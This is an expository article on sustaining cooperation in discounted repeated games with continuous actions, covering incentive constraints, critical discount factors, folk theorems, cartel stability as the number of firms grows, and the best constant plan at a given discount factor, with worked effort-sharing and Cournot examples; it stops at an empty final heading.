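# Sustaining Cooperation in Discounted Repeated Games with Continuous Actions

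## The repeated game, the plan and the discount factor

A repeated game is game theory's standard model of a long-term relationship. The same players face the same decision every period, and each can base today's choice on what the others did before. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, lists applications such as collusion among firms, dealings between a firm and its suppliers, informal insurance in developing countries, and reciprocal altruism in biology. In all of these, cooperation can survive without a court to enforce it, because whoever cheats today can expect worse treatment later. This threat works only if players care enough about the future, and the discount factor measures how much they care.

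### The stage game and two examples

The *stage game* is the one-period game that the players repeat. It has a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. In the textbook case, the prisoner's dilemma, a player can only cooperate or defect. In LSE's lecture notes *Repeated Games*, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

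Few relationships are that stark. With *continuous actions*, each player picks a number from an interval, and so chooses how much to cooperate. The running example is about the simplest game of this kind. Two players each choose $c \ge 0$, the amount they do for the other, and player $i$ earns

$$c_j - \frac{c_i^2}{2}.$$

Each unit of the other player's effort raises a player's payoff by one. A player's own effort $c$ lowers their payoff at an increasing rate, by 0.005 at $c = 0.1$, 0.5 at $c = 1$ and 2 at $c = 2$.

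A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Player $i$'s own $c$ only lowers $i$'s payoff, so $i$'s best choice is 0 whatever the other player does. In equilibrium, both choose 0 and earn 0. The *first-best* is the plan that maximizes the joint payoff, ignoring incentives. The joint payoff is $(c_1 - c_1^2/2) + (c_2 - c_2^2/2)$. Each bracket is largest at $c = 1$, so each player earns $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$. If both choose $c = 0.5$, each earns 0.375, which is three quarters of the first-best payoff for half the effort.

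A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible:

$$\min_{a_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_i$ is player $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ the actions of everyone else and $u_i$ player $i$'s payoff. In the running example the worst the other player can do is to choose 0. The best answer is also 0, and the minmax payoff is 0. This number is a floor for the repeated game too. As Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, points out, a player who knows the others' strategies can respond to their actions in every period, so no equilibrium leaves anyone with less than the minmax payoff.

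Ray assumes that each player's action set is closed and bounded and that payoffs vary continuously with actions, which guarantees that best responses exist. The set $c \ge 0$ is unbounded, but capping $c$ at some high number fixes this without affecting the results, since a player can always secure 0 by doing nothing and would never go along with a plan that demanded an enormous $c$.

The other example is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce. Firm $i$ produces $q_i$ at no cost and earns $q_i(1 - Q)$, where $Q = q_1 + q_2$ is total output and $1 - Q$ is the price. The best reply to a rival's output $q_j$ is $(1 - q_j)/2$, so in the Nash equilibrium each firm produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Joint profit is highest when the firms together produce the monopoly output of 1/2. If they split it equally, each produces 1/4 and earns 1/8, so more cooperation means lower output.

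The minmax payoff in the duopoly is 0, because a rival who produces 1 drives the price to zero or below, and the other firm can then do no better than shut down. The Nash payoff of 1/9 is therefore above the minmax payoff, whereas the two are equal in the running example. The second example is included because this gap leaves room for punishments harsher than a return to the Nash equilibrium.

In the duopoly, "first-best" and "welfare" refer to the two firms' profit and leave out buyers. Moving from the Nash equilibrium to the joint optimum raises the price from 1/3 to 1/2. The firms gain about 0.028 between them, and buyers lose about 0.097 in consumer surplus (the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay). This kind of cooperation is a cartel; Ball (2025), in *Implicit Cartels*, gives the oil exporters' group OPEC as the classic case.

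### Plans, strategies and the value of the future

The players repeat the stage game without a fixed end, and everyone sees all past actions. The *history* at any date is the record of all actions taken so far. A *strategy* assigns an action to every possible history, including those the player never expects to see. Together, the players' strategies produce a *path*, the sequence of actions taken in each period. The *cooperative plan* is the path the players follow if nobody deviates.

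The distinction between path and strategy matters because the strategy includes threats that never appear on the path. In the running example, suppose each player chooses $c = 1$ as long as both have always chosen 1, and chooses 0 forever after anything else. If both follow this strategy, an observer sees only 1s, even though the threat of 0s sustains cooperation. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*, or Nash reversion, since the punishment is the stage game's Nash equilibrium played forever.

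Players discount future payoffs by a *discount factor* $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A payoff one period ahead counts $\delta$ times as much as the same payoff today, a payoff two periods ahead $\delta^2$ times as much, and so on. If a period lasts $\Delta$ units of time and the *discount rate* is $\rho$, then $\delta = e^{-\rho\Delta}$. Shorter periods therefore bring $\delta$ closer to 1 even if players are no more patient, which matters in continuous time.

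A payoff of 1/2 in every period adds up to $\tfrac12(1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \tfrac12/(1-\delta)$, which is 5 at $\delta = 0.9$ and 50 at $\delta = 0.99$. These totals are awkward to compare with one period's payoff. The usual remedy is to multiply the stream by $1 - \delta$, which gives its *average value*:

$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t u_t.$$

A player who earns 1/2 in every period then has an average value of 1/2 at every $\delta$. A player who earns 1 today and 0 in every later period has an average value of $1 - \delta$, which is 0.1 at $\delta = 0.9$.

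A player's average value depends on the timing of payoffs as well as their size. Suppose the players in the running example take turns, one choosing $c = 1$ while the other chooses 0. At $\delta = 0.9$, the player who receives first has an average value of about 0.29, and the player who gives first has about 0.21. Both are worse off than with a steady payoff of 1/2. One reason is that effort costs rise so steeply that it is wasteful to leave one player idle while the other works.

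Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, notes that $\delta$ can also stand for the probability that the game continues from one period to the next. The players then reach period $t$ with probability $\delta^t$, so a patient player who adds up expected payoffs computes the same sum as one who discounts. At $\delta = 0.9$ the game lasts ten periods on average. If players are impatient and the game may also end, the two effects multiply, so a time preference of 0.95 and a continuation probability of 0.9 give $\delta = 0.855$.

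A long relationship with a known last period is quite different from one that will probably end soon. In a known last period no later retaliation is possible, so both players in the running example choose 0. Their choices in the period before therefore can't change what comes next, so they choose 0 then too, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, mention two ways to sustain cooperation despite a known last period. One is a small doubt about whether the other player is fully rational. The other is a stage game with several Nash equilibria, so that the players can reward good behaviour with a good equilibrium in the last period and punish bad behaviour with a poor one. Neither the running example nor the duopoly has more than one equilibrium, so from here on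 the game has no fixed last period.

### Credible threats, one deviation at a time

A Nash equilibrium of the repeated game rules out profitable departures from the plan, but it does not require that players would want to carry out the threats that support the plan. In the duopoly, suppose each firm produces 1/4 and threatens to produce 1 forever if the other ever deviates. A deviating firm does best by producing 3/8, which earns 9/64 once and nothing afterwards. Following the plan is therefore optimal if $1/8 \ge (1-\delta)\,9/64$, or equivalently if $\delta$ is at least 1/9. So the joint optimum is a Nash equilibrium outcome even when the firms are very impatient. But neither firm would carry out the threat. Against a rival that has shut down, a firm producing 1 earns nothing and could earn 1/4 by cutting its output to 1/2.

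A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such bluffs, because it is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating after any history, including histories in which somebody has already deviated. If the stage game has a Nash equilibrium, then playing it in every period, whatever has happened, is subgame perfect. In the running example, this means $c = 0$ forever. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, and Ray warns against assuming that players will reach the best equilibrium just because it exists.

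By the *one-shot deviation principle*, a set of strategies in a game with discounting and bounded payoffs is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player, after any history, can gain by changing a single action and then returning to the strategy. This makes subgame perfection much easier to check. Otherwise, we would have to consider every possible deviation after each of infinitely many histories, including those that accept a loss now to set up a gain ten periods later.

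A subgame-perfect equilibrium clearly passes this test. More surprisingly, passing it is also sufficient for subgame perfection. Suppose some alternative strategy raises a player's average value by $g > 0$ after some history, and let $M$ be the largest possible difference between two stage-game payoffs. The player's choices from $T$ periods on can change the average value by at most $\delta^T M$. Because $\delta < 1$, some $T$ makes this smaller than $g/2$. The player can therefore return to the original strategy after $T$ periods and keep more than half the gain.

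That leaves finitely many departures. After the last one, the player follows the original strategy again, so viewed from that period it is a single deviation. If it isn't profitable, the player can cancel it without loss and consider the one before it in the same way. The player cannot cancel every departure, because the gain would then be zero, so some single deviation must be profitable.

The LSE notes include an example in which the single-deviation principle fails without discounting. One person chooses $a$ or $b$ in every period, and gets 1 for choosing $a$ infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing $b$ is a mistake, but switching to $a$ in a single period doesn't improve on it. The principle needs events far enough away to hardly matter, a property called continuity at infinity. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, proves the principle from that property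 and allows infinitely many actions, so it holds for a choice of $c$ from an interval as well as a choice between cooperating and defecting.

We can apply the one-shot deviation principle to grim trigger in the running example. Once somebody has deviated, both players choose 0 forever. A single departure from this lowers the player's payoff now and changes nothing later, so nobody gains by it. We still need to check only the histories in which everybody has kept to the plan, and players face the same decision in all of them.

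### The folk theorem and what it does not settle

The *folk theorem* describes what very patient players can achieve. It got its name because game theorists knew the rough result before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved the precise version for discounted games. Let $V$ be the set of feasible payoff vectors, meaning those that some combination of actions produces in the stage game, together with all weighted averages of them. Let $V^*$ be the set of vectors in $V$ that give every player strictly more than their minmax payoff. The theorem is as follows.

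> Suppose that there are two players, or that there are $n$ players and $V^*$ has dimension $n$. Then for every payoff vector $v$ in $V^*$ there is a $\underline{\delta} < 1$ such that, for every $\delta$ between $\underline{\delta}$ and 1, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player $i$ has average value $v_i$.

The players obtain the weighted averages by coordinating on a shared random draw, though they can usually do without one. For payoffs above each player's worst stage-game Nash payoff, *Refundable Deposits* (2026) gives a version in which a fixed sequence of actions yields exactly $v$ once $\delta$ is high enough, and the continuation payoff stays close to $v$ at every date.

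In the two-player proof, both players minmax each other for a set number of periods after any deviation, then return to the plan. Any deviation during the punishment restarts it. Abreu's *optimal penal codes* are the harshest punishments of this kind that are still credible. With three or more players, it may be impossible for everyone to minmax everyone else at once. The players who carry out a punishment may then suffer from it, and they need a reward afterwards that does not also reward the offender. The dimension condition guarantees that such rewards exist.

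Fudenberg and Maskin show with an example that some condition is necessary. Three players each choose one of two actions, and all three get 1 if they all match and 0 if they don't. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium, at any $\delta$, gives less than 1/4. Whatever the players are meant to do, even if they randomise, one of them can get at least 1/4 in the current period by deviating. If $w$ is the worst equilibrium value, then $w \ge (1-\delta)\tfrac14 + \delta w$, which gives $w \ge 1/4$. Since all three always receive the same payoff, the players cannot punish a deviator more harshly than the others.

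Identical payoffs are a special case of equivalent utilities, where one player's payoff is a constant plus a positive multiple of another's. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) shows that the theorem holds if no two players have equivalent utilities. This condition is weaker than full dimension, and it is also necessary in games where no two players can be pushed down to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time. If player $j$ refuses to punish player $i$, the others must be able to leave $j$ worse off than if $j$ had gone along, and they cannot do so if the payoffs of $i$ and $j$ always rise and fall together.

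Both papers state their theorems for finitely many actions, but this makes little difference for the two examples. The two-player proof needs only that best and worst payoffs exist, and Ray's assumptions guarantee this. A simpler result from 1971 is enough for the running example. Friedman proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any payoffs above those of a stage-game Nash equilibrium by threatening Nash reversion. In the running example the Nash and minmax payoffs are both 0, so his theorem covers all of $V^*$. In the duopoly it covers only plans that pay each firm more than 1/9, and the folk theorem adds those that pay one or both firms between 0 and 1/9.

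The result allows a wide range of payoffs. Patient players in the running example can sustain 1/2 each, but they can also sustain payoffs barely above 0 for both, or almost 0.945 for one and almost 0 for the other. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, describe two common complaints about discounted repeated games, that the theory typically cannot rule out any combination of actions and that its predictions depend on everyone knowing the exact discount factor. They study strategies that remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor, and find that a folk theorem still holds when players observe each other's actions perfectly, with a somewhat different minmax payoff.

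The theorem's main limitation for studying how much players can cooperate is that it guarantees only that the threshold $\underline{\delta}$, which depends on the target $v$, is below 1. It does not show which plans two players can sustain if their $\delta$ is 0.3 or 0.6. Wolitzky observes that the set of equilibrium payoffs at a particular $\delta$ is usually hard to characterise, and that researchers find it numerically more often than analytically.

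In the prisoner's dilemma, the scope for cooperation can change abruptly with $\delta$. Fudenberg and Maskin give a version in which players can only defect when $\delta$ is below 1/2 but can cooperate in every period when it is exactly 1/2. Players who choose $c$ from an interval have more options. If $\delta$ is too low to sustain $c = 1$, they can try 0.9 or 0.4, which reduces both the temptation to cheat and the payoff that cheating puts at risk.

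## The incentive constraint: the gain from deviating against the loss from retaliation

Whether a smaller $c$ makes cooperation easier to sustain depends on which shrinks faster, the gain from deviating or the loss from retaliation. To compare them, we have to measure both in the same units.

### One player's choice in one period

Take any cooperative plan, and let $c_t$ stand for the actions that all the players are meant to take in period $t$. Player $i$ earns $u_i(c_t)$ in that period by following the plan. The *deviation gain* $G_i(c_t)$ is the most that player $i$ could add to this payoff by choosing a different action while the others keep to the plan:

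$$G_i(c_t) = \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, c_{-i,t}) - u_i(c_t).$$

Two more numbers describe the future. $V_{i,t+1}$ is player $i$'s average value from the next period on if everybody follows the plan, and $v_i^P$ is player $i$'s average value if the others switch to the punishment. An average value puts weight $1-\delta$ on the current period and $\delta$ on everything after it. Following the plan is therefore worth $(1-\delta)u_i(c_t) + \delta V_{i,t+1}$, and the best deviation is worth $(1-\delta)[u_i(c_t) + G_i(c_t)] + \delta v_i^P$. The current payoff cancels, so deviating doesn't pay if

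$$(1-\delta)\,G_i(c_t) \le \delta\,(V_{i,t+1} - v_i^P).$$

This is the *incentive constraint*. The left side is the one-period gain from deviating, and the right side is the discounted loss from retaliation. Dividing both sides by $1-\delta$ shows that the player compares a single gain of $G_i$ with $\delta/(1-\delta)$ times the loss per period. This multiple rises with patience, from 1 at $\delta = 0.5$ to 9 at $\delta = 0.9$ and 99 at $\delta = 0.99$.

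The constraint uses the most profitable deviation because every deviation triggers the same punishment. In the running example, a player who chooses 0.99 when the plan is 1 faces the same retaliation as one who chooses 0, so a player who deviates may as well choose 0.

Each player needs a separate constraint because each decides alone, and their gains from deviating can differ. If the players in the running example take turns, with one choosing $c = 1$ while the other chooses 0, the player choosing 0 gains nothing by deviating, but the player choosing 1 could gain 1/2 by switching to 0.

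Each period needs its own constraint because players may prefer to follow a plan at the start but deviate from it later. Suppose they intend to choose $c = 1$ for ten periods and 0 from then on, with grim trigger as the punishment and $\delta = 0.9$. At the start, following this plan has an average value of about 0.33, compared with 0.1 for cheating at once. But in the tenth period a player chooses 0, because cheating then forfeits no future payoff. The constraint also fails in the ninth period, when choosing 1 instead of 0 lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 and protects a payoff of 0.5 one period later, which is worth only 0.45 today. The constraint holds in the first eight periods, but the plan is not an equilibrium because the constraint must hold in every period.

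### Why the constraints are enough

A plan is sustainable exactly when every player's constraint holds in every period, for punishments that are themselves subgame-perfect equilibria.

The constraints are sufficient because the players can follow the plan until one of them alone deviates, then switch to the equilibrium that punishes that player. After the switch, nobody gains by deviating because they are playing an equilibrium. Before the switch, the constraints rule out profitable single deviations and therefore, by the one-shot deviation principle, more complicated ones too. The strategies can ignore simultaneous deviations by several players because equilibrium only requires that no player gain by deviating alone.

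The constraints are also necessary. Suppose some subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the plan, and player $i$ makes the best available deviation in period $t$. Subgame perfection requires the play that the strategies prescribe next to be an equilibrium too. The constraint must hold with player $i$'s value from that equilibrium as $v_i^P$, because otherwise player $i$ would deviate. It therefore also holds with the lowest value that any subgame-perfect equilibrium gives player $i$, since a lower $v_i^P$ makes deviating less attractive.

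Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that each player has a worst pure-strategy equilibrium. It follows that $n$ players never need more than $n+1$ paths, the plan itself and one punishment for each player. The punishment can be the same whatever the size of the deviation and whenever it occurs. If a player deviates from their own punishment, it can restart from the beginning. Abreu notes that this simplification depends on discounting.

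Ray warns that finding the worst equilibrium can be difficult. A common shortcut is to check the constraints using a punishment known to be credible. A plan that passes is sustainable, but one that fails might still be sustainable with a harsher punishment.

### Nash reversion and the critical discount factor

Nash reversion is always credible, and Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, built his theorem on it.

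Suppose the players take the same actions in every period. Write $u^C$ for a player's payoff from cooperating, $u^D$ for the payoff from the best deviation and $u^N$ for the Nash payoff. Then $V_{t+1} = u^C$ at every date and $v^P = u^N$, and the infinite list of constraints reduces to one for each player:

$$(1-\delta)(u^D - u^C) \le \delta(u^C - u^N).$$

Solving for $\delta$ gives

$$\delta \ge \delta^* = \frac{u^D - u^C}{u^D - u^N}.$$

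The *critical discount factor* $\delta^*$ is the lowest $\delta$ at which this plan survives with this punishment. The formula is easier to read with $G = u^D - u^C$ for the deviation gain and $S = u^C - u^N$ for the surplus from cooperation. The denominator is then $G + S$, so

$$\delta^* = \frac{G}{G+S}.$$

$\delta^*$ depends only on the ratio of the one-period gain from deviating to the loss in each period of punishment. If the gain and loss are equal, $\delta^*$ is 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma from the LSE notes, for example, a player gains 1 by defecting (3 instead of 2) and then loses 1 in every later period (1 instead of 2).

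Friedman's theorem follows. If a plan pays every player more than the Nash payoff, $S$ is positive for everyone and each player's $\delta^*$ is below 1. Players can sustain the plan if their discount factor is at least the largest $\delta^*$. If the stage game has several Nash equilibria, they can threaten each player with the equilibrium that pays that player least, which lowers the thresholds.

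In the running example, suppose both players choose $c$ in every period. Each earns $c - c^2/2$. A deviator stops making any effort and earns $c$, so the deviation gain is $G(c) = c^2/2$. The Nash payoff is 0, and the constraint is

$$(1-\delta)\frac{c^2}{2} \le \delta\left(c - \frac{c^2}{2}\right).$$

The terms in $\delta c^2/2$ cancel, which leaves $c^2/2 \le \delta c$, or

$$c \le 2\delta.$$

Full cooperation, $c = 1$, therefore requires $\delta \ge 1/2$, while $c = 0.5$ requires only $\delta \ge 1/4$. A smaller $c$ is easier to sustain because the gain from deviating is proportional to $c^2$, while the surplus is roughly proportional to $c$ when $c$ is small. At $c = 0.1$ the gain from deviating is 0.005 and the surplus is 0.095, so a player who deviates gains about a twentieth of what they lose in each period of punishment.

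Nash reversion already holds a deviator to the minmax payoff in this example, so no other punishment could sustain a constant $c$ above $2\delta$. The constraint still allows excessive effort. At $\delta = 0.9$ the players can sustain $c = 1.8$, where each earns only 0.18, compared with 0.5 at $c = 1$.

In the duopoly, a firm earns 1/8 at the joint optimum, 9/64 from the best deviation and 1/9 in the Nash equilibrium. Hence

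$$\delta^* = \frac{9/64 - 1/8}{9/64 - 1/9} = \frac{1/64}{17/576} = \frac{9}{17} \approx 0.53.$$

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Networks Problem Set #9* gives the same threshold. Cooperation may be possible below it if a credible punishment can leave a firm with less than the 1/9 it earns under Nash reversion.

In theory, it matters only whether the players' discount factor $\delta$ reaches the critical value $\delta^*$. Bruttel (2009), in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, points out that economists often treat a higher $\delta^*$ as a sign of a less stable cartel, although standard theory has no notion of a degree of stability. Firms with $\delta = 0.9$ can sustain the joint optimum whether the threshold is 0.53 or 0.85. Because only the threshold matters, players don't have to know $\delta$ precisely. Grim trigger with $c = 1$ is optimal at every $\delta \geq 1/2$,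 so it is an equilibrium of the kind that Cavounidis and colleagues study.

### What moves the threshold

A plan is harder to sustain if the deviation gain is larger, the surplus from cooperation is smaller or the punishment is milder. In the duopoly, adding 0.001 to the cooperative profit of 0.125, with the other two profits fixed, lowers the threshold by about 0.034. Adding the same amount to the deviation profit raises it by about 0.015, and adding it to the Nash profit raises it by about 0.019. The threat to produce 1 forever, which is not credible but would leave a deviator with nothing, required a $\delta$ of only 1/9, compared with 9/17 under Nash reversion.

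Fiercer competition can therefore help a cartel. A change that lowers the profit firms would earn without cooperating, but leaves the profits from colluding and deviating the same, makes the punishment harsher and collusion easier. Buccirossi (2022), in *Theory of Collusion*, calls this the "topsy-turvy principle". It is hard to apply to real markets because most changes affect several profits at once.

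*On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution* (Escrihuela-Villar, 2026) studies two firms that sell different versions of a product as buyers become more willing to switch between them. The Nash profit falls relative to the cooperative profit, which makes punishment harsher. But the gain from deviating also rises, because a deviator can take more business from its rival, and this effect is stronger. In one set of calculations with firms that choose quantities, the threshold discount factor rises from 0.57 at an elasticity of substitution of about 1.1 to 0.68 at 2 and 0.90 at 5.

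Differences between players also matter, because the plan fails if even one prefers to cheat. Buccirossi considers two firms that charge the same price but have unequal market shares. Buyers all go to the cheaper firm, so a firm that undercuts slightly takes the whole market for one period, and afterwards neither earns anything. If the firms split the market 60 to 40, the larger has a threshold of 0.4 and the smaller one of 0.6, since the smaller firm has more to gain by taking everything. They can therefore sustain the high price only if $\delta$ is at least 0.6. If the same firms also meet in a second, equally profitable market with the shares reversed, each has half of the combined profit and both thresholds are 1/2. The second market helps because it evens out the firms' positions. Having more profit at stake would not help by itself, since a firm can cheat in both markets at once.

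### More firms in the cartel

Suppose $n$ firms choose quantities as in the duopoly, with no costs and a price of $1 - Q$. At the joint optimum each produces $1/(2n)$ and earns $1/(4n)$. In the Nash equilibrium each earns $1/(n+1)^2$. A firm that deviates from the joint optimum faces a combined output of $(n-1)/(2n)$ from the others. Its best reply is to produce $(n+1)/(4n)$, which earns $(n+1)^2/(16n^2)$. Putting these three profits into the formula for $\delta^*$ and simplifying gives

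$$\delta^* = \frac{(n+1)^2}{n^2 + 6n + 1}.$$

For $n = 2$, $\delta^*$ is again 9/17. The gap between $\delta^*$ and 1 is $4n/(n^2+6n+1)$, or roughly $4/n$ when there are many firms, so $\delta^*$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

| Firms | Deviation gain $G$ | Surplus per firm $S$ | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0156 | 0.0139 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.0208 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.0352 | 0.0225 | 0.61 |
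| 5 | 0.0400 | 0.0222 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.0506 | 0.0167 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.0613 | 0.0024 | 0.96 |

In a large cartel, each firm produces little and earns a small share of the profit. A firm that cheats can expand its output many times over while the others hold the price up. As the number of firms grows, the deviation gain therefore rises towards 1/16, while the surplus per firm eventually shrinks towards zero. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a textbook chapter on cartels, reaches the same limit for firms with any constant unit cost.

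The surplus rises until there are four firms and then falls, because adding competitors at first lowers Nash profits more than cartel profits. Coleff and Rubbini (2025) use this mechanism to argue that, under broad conditions, firms' incentives to collude can increase with their number, which would help explain why some known cartels have many members. In the linear example, each member of a cartel of ten earns about three times the Nash profit, compared with 1.125 times in a cartel of two. Members of the larger cartel gain more from colluding but must still be more patient, because the deviation gain grows faster than the surplus.

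Constant unit costs make this problem worse, since nothing but the falling price stops a deviator from expanding. Suppose instead that producing $q$ costs $\kappa q^2/2$, so that each extra unit costs more than the last. The same steps give

$$\delta^* = \frac{(n+1+\kappa)^2}{(n+1+\kappa)^2 + (2+\kappa)(2n+\kappa)}.$$

With ten firms and $\kappa = 10$, the threshold is 0.55 instead of 0.75. It still approaches 1 as $n$ grows with $\kappa$ fixed, but more slowly. Colombo and Grillo (2007), in *Collusion-Enhancing Institutions in Dispersed Oligopolies*, argue that industries with many firms need deliberately designed institutions to offset the effect of the number of firms.

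Firms that compete on price have a threshold of $1 - 1/n$, which also tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Ray shows that this threshold is the same for every price between unit cost and the monopoly price. A firm that deviates takes the whole market's profit instead of its $1/n$ share, then loses that share under retaliation. A lower price reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so being able to choose one doesn't help these firms cooperate. A continuous choice alone is therefore not enough to make small steps useful, and they help in the running example because costs rise with the square of effort.

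A larger group does not always need more patience. Suppose $n$ players each earn the sum of the others' $c$ minus $c^2/2$. The first-best is now $c = n-1$, because each player's effort benefits $n-1$ others. The deviation gain and the surplus are both $(n-1)^2/2$, so the threshold is 1/2 for a group of any size. If the players keep to $c = 1$ instead, the threshold falls to 1/4 with three players and 1/20 with eleven, since everybody has more to lose and cheating still saves only 1/2. Delbono and Lambertini (2015), in *Parabolic Cylinders and Folk Theorems*, prove that the threshold for the joint optimum is 1/2 for any number of players in games where a player's payoff is quadratic in their own action and linear in everyone else's. Their examples include teams that share their output equally and countries in an arms race. In the Cournot game, by contrast, the effect of rivals' output on a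 firm's profit is proportional to the firm's own output, so expanding is especially profitable when many rivals hold back.

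## The best plan for a given discount factor

In the running example, grim trigger can sustain any constant effort up to $2\delta$, so players with $\delta = 0.25$ can choose $c = 0.5$ in every period and earn 0.375 each. They might do better by varying their effort, perhaps working hard at first and easing off later, or starting small and building up. Abreu wrote in 1986 that nobody had systematically studied how much collusion credible threats can sustain at an arbitrary discount factor. He thought this had "some claims to being the essential question at issue" (quoted in the blog post *A note on Abreu (1986)*, 2005).

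### Why the best plan is constant

Take a symmetric game, in which all players have the same set of actions and swapping two players' actions swaps their payoffs. Suppose that they also share the same $\delta$. A *symmetric plan* asks everybody to choose the same action $c_t$ in period $t$, though $c_t$ can change from one period to the next. Let $\pi(c)$ be each player's payoff when everybody chooses $c$. All players are in the same position, so there is only one incentive constraint per period:

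$$(1-\delta)\,G(c_t) \le \delta\,(V_{t+1} - v^P).$$

The punishment value $v^P$ is a fixed number, such as 0 in the running example or 1/9 in the duopoly with Nash reversion.

Let $v^*$ be the highest average value that any sustainable symmetric plan gives a player. (There is a highest one because, as Ray shows, equilibrium values form a closed and bounded set.) If a plan is sustainable, then so is the part of it that remains at any later date, which means that $V_{t+1}$ cannot exceed $v^*$. Every action in every sustainable symmetric plan therefore satisfies

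$$(1-\delta)\,G(c_t) \le \delta\,(v^* - v^P).$$

Take a plan that achieves $v^*$. Its value is a weighted average of the payoffs $\pi(c_0), \pi(c_1), \dots$, so at least one of them is $v^*$ or more. Call the action in that period $c^*$, and suppose the players choose it in every period instead. Each of them then earns $\pi(c^*) \ge v^*$ forever, and a deviator loses $\pi(c^*) - v^P \ge v^* - v^P$ in each period of punishment. Since $c^*$ satisfies the inequality above, it also satisfies the new plan's constraint in every period. The constant plan is therefore sustainable, and its value is exactly $v^*$ because $v^*$ is the maximum.

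Ray proves this for symmetric games such as Cournot oligopoly, with the harshest symmetric equilibrium as the punishment. The steps above work for any credible punishment whose value does not depend on the plan.

In the running example at $\delta = 0.25$, the best future the players can promise each other is worth 0.375 each. The constraint is then $0.75\,c^2/2 \le 0.25 \times 0.375$, which gives $c \le 0.5$. Effort cannot exceed 0.5 in any period, because the players cannot sustain a future worth more than 0.375 each. They can choose lower effort in some periods, but this reduces the plan's average value. For example, starting with one period at $c = 0.3$ and then moving to 0.5 lowers the average from 0.375 to 0.285.

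Random plans don't help either. If the players observe a shared coin toss before each period and let it determine how hard they work, the value of the best plan is an average over both tosses and periods. Some action in the plan therefore still gives a payoff of at least $v^*$, and the players can repeat that action forever.

The proof doesn't cover plans that treat players differently, and these can be better for firms in an oligopoly. Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) shows that efficient asymmetric plans in an oligopoly change a great deal over time, and that the firm earning more sometimes becomes the one earning less.

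In the running example, however, asymmetric plans cannot raise the joint payoff. Let $W^*$ be the highest joint value of any sustainable plan. Adding the two players' constraints shows that efforts $c_1$ and $c_2$ in any period must satisfy $(1-\delta)(c_1^2 + c_2^2)/2 \le \delta W^*$. In the best plan, some period has a joint payoff of at least $W^*$. If both players instead choose the average of that period's two efforts forever, the total benefit is the same, and the total cost and total deviation gain are no higher, because both rise with the square of effort. This equal, constant plan is therefore sustainable and at least as good as any other.

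### Closing in on the value

The proof assumes $v^*$ is known. When it isn't, we can use the same inequality to find it, starting from a number that is certainly too high.

In the running example, no plan can give each player more than the first-best payoff of 0.5. At $\delta = 0.25$, a future worth at most 0.5 supports an effort of at most 0.577, since $0.75\,c^2/2$ must not exceed $0.25 \times 0.5$. Both players then earn 0.411. No period of any sustainable symmetric plan can pay more than this, which lowers the upper bound on the value of the whole plan from 0.5 to 0.411. A future worth at most 0.411 supports even less effort, so the bound falls again, and the argument can be repeated.

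| Round | Bound on the future value | Highest effort it supports | Payoff at that effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.411 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.523 | 0.386 |
| 3 | 0.386 | 0.508 | 0.379 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.502 | 0.376 |
| Limit | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.375 |

The bound never falls below $v^*$, because each round only excludes values that no plan can reach. It converges to 0.375. A future worth 0.375 supports an effort of 0.5, which gives a payoff of 0.375, so the players can sustain this effort forever and the limit is $v^*$. Near the limit, each round removes about two thirds of the remaining error. At $\delta = 0.45$, it removes about nine tenths.

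For any $\delta$ below 1/2, one round replaces the bound $v$ with

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\delta v}{1-\delta}} - \frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}.$$

The square root is the effort, and the other term is its cost. The whole expression equals $v$ at $v = 2\delta(1-\delta)$, where the effort is $2\delta$. It also equals $v$ at $v = 0$, since players who expect nothing from the future do nothing today, so the method has to start from the top. But zero is unstable, because the prospect of a small benefit tomorrow supports an effort today that is worth several times as much. Starting from 0.01 at $\delta = 0.25$, the method produces 0.078, 0.202, 0.300 and 0.347, and climbs towards the same 0.375.

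The same idea works for sets of payoffs, including asymmetric ones. Ray takes a set $E$ of payoff vectors and asks which payoffs the players could support if all continuation values, after obedience or deviation, had to come from $E$. The set of all subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs is the largest $E$ for which the supportable payoffs are exactly $E$. Ray compares this condition to the central equation of dynamic programming, which also defines a value in terms of itself.

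A set of payoffs is *self-generating*, a term from Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), if every payoff in it can be supported by continuation payoffs that are also in it. Every payoff in such a set is an equilibrium payoff. In the running example at $\delta = 0.25$, the payoff vectors $(0, 0)$ and $(0.375, 0.375)$ form a self-generating set. Effort of 0.5 supports the higher payoff, with a continuation payoff of 0.375 if both players comply and 0 if one deviates. Zero effort supports the lower payoff, with a continuation payoff of 0 whether or not anyone deviates. We can therefore verify that 0.375 is an equilibrium value without writing out any strategies.

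### The payoff at each discount factor

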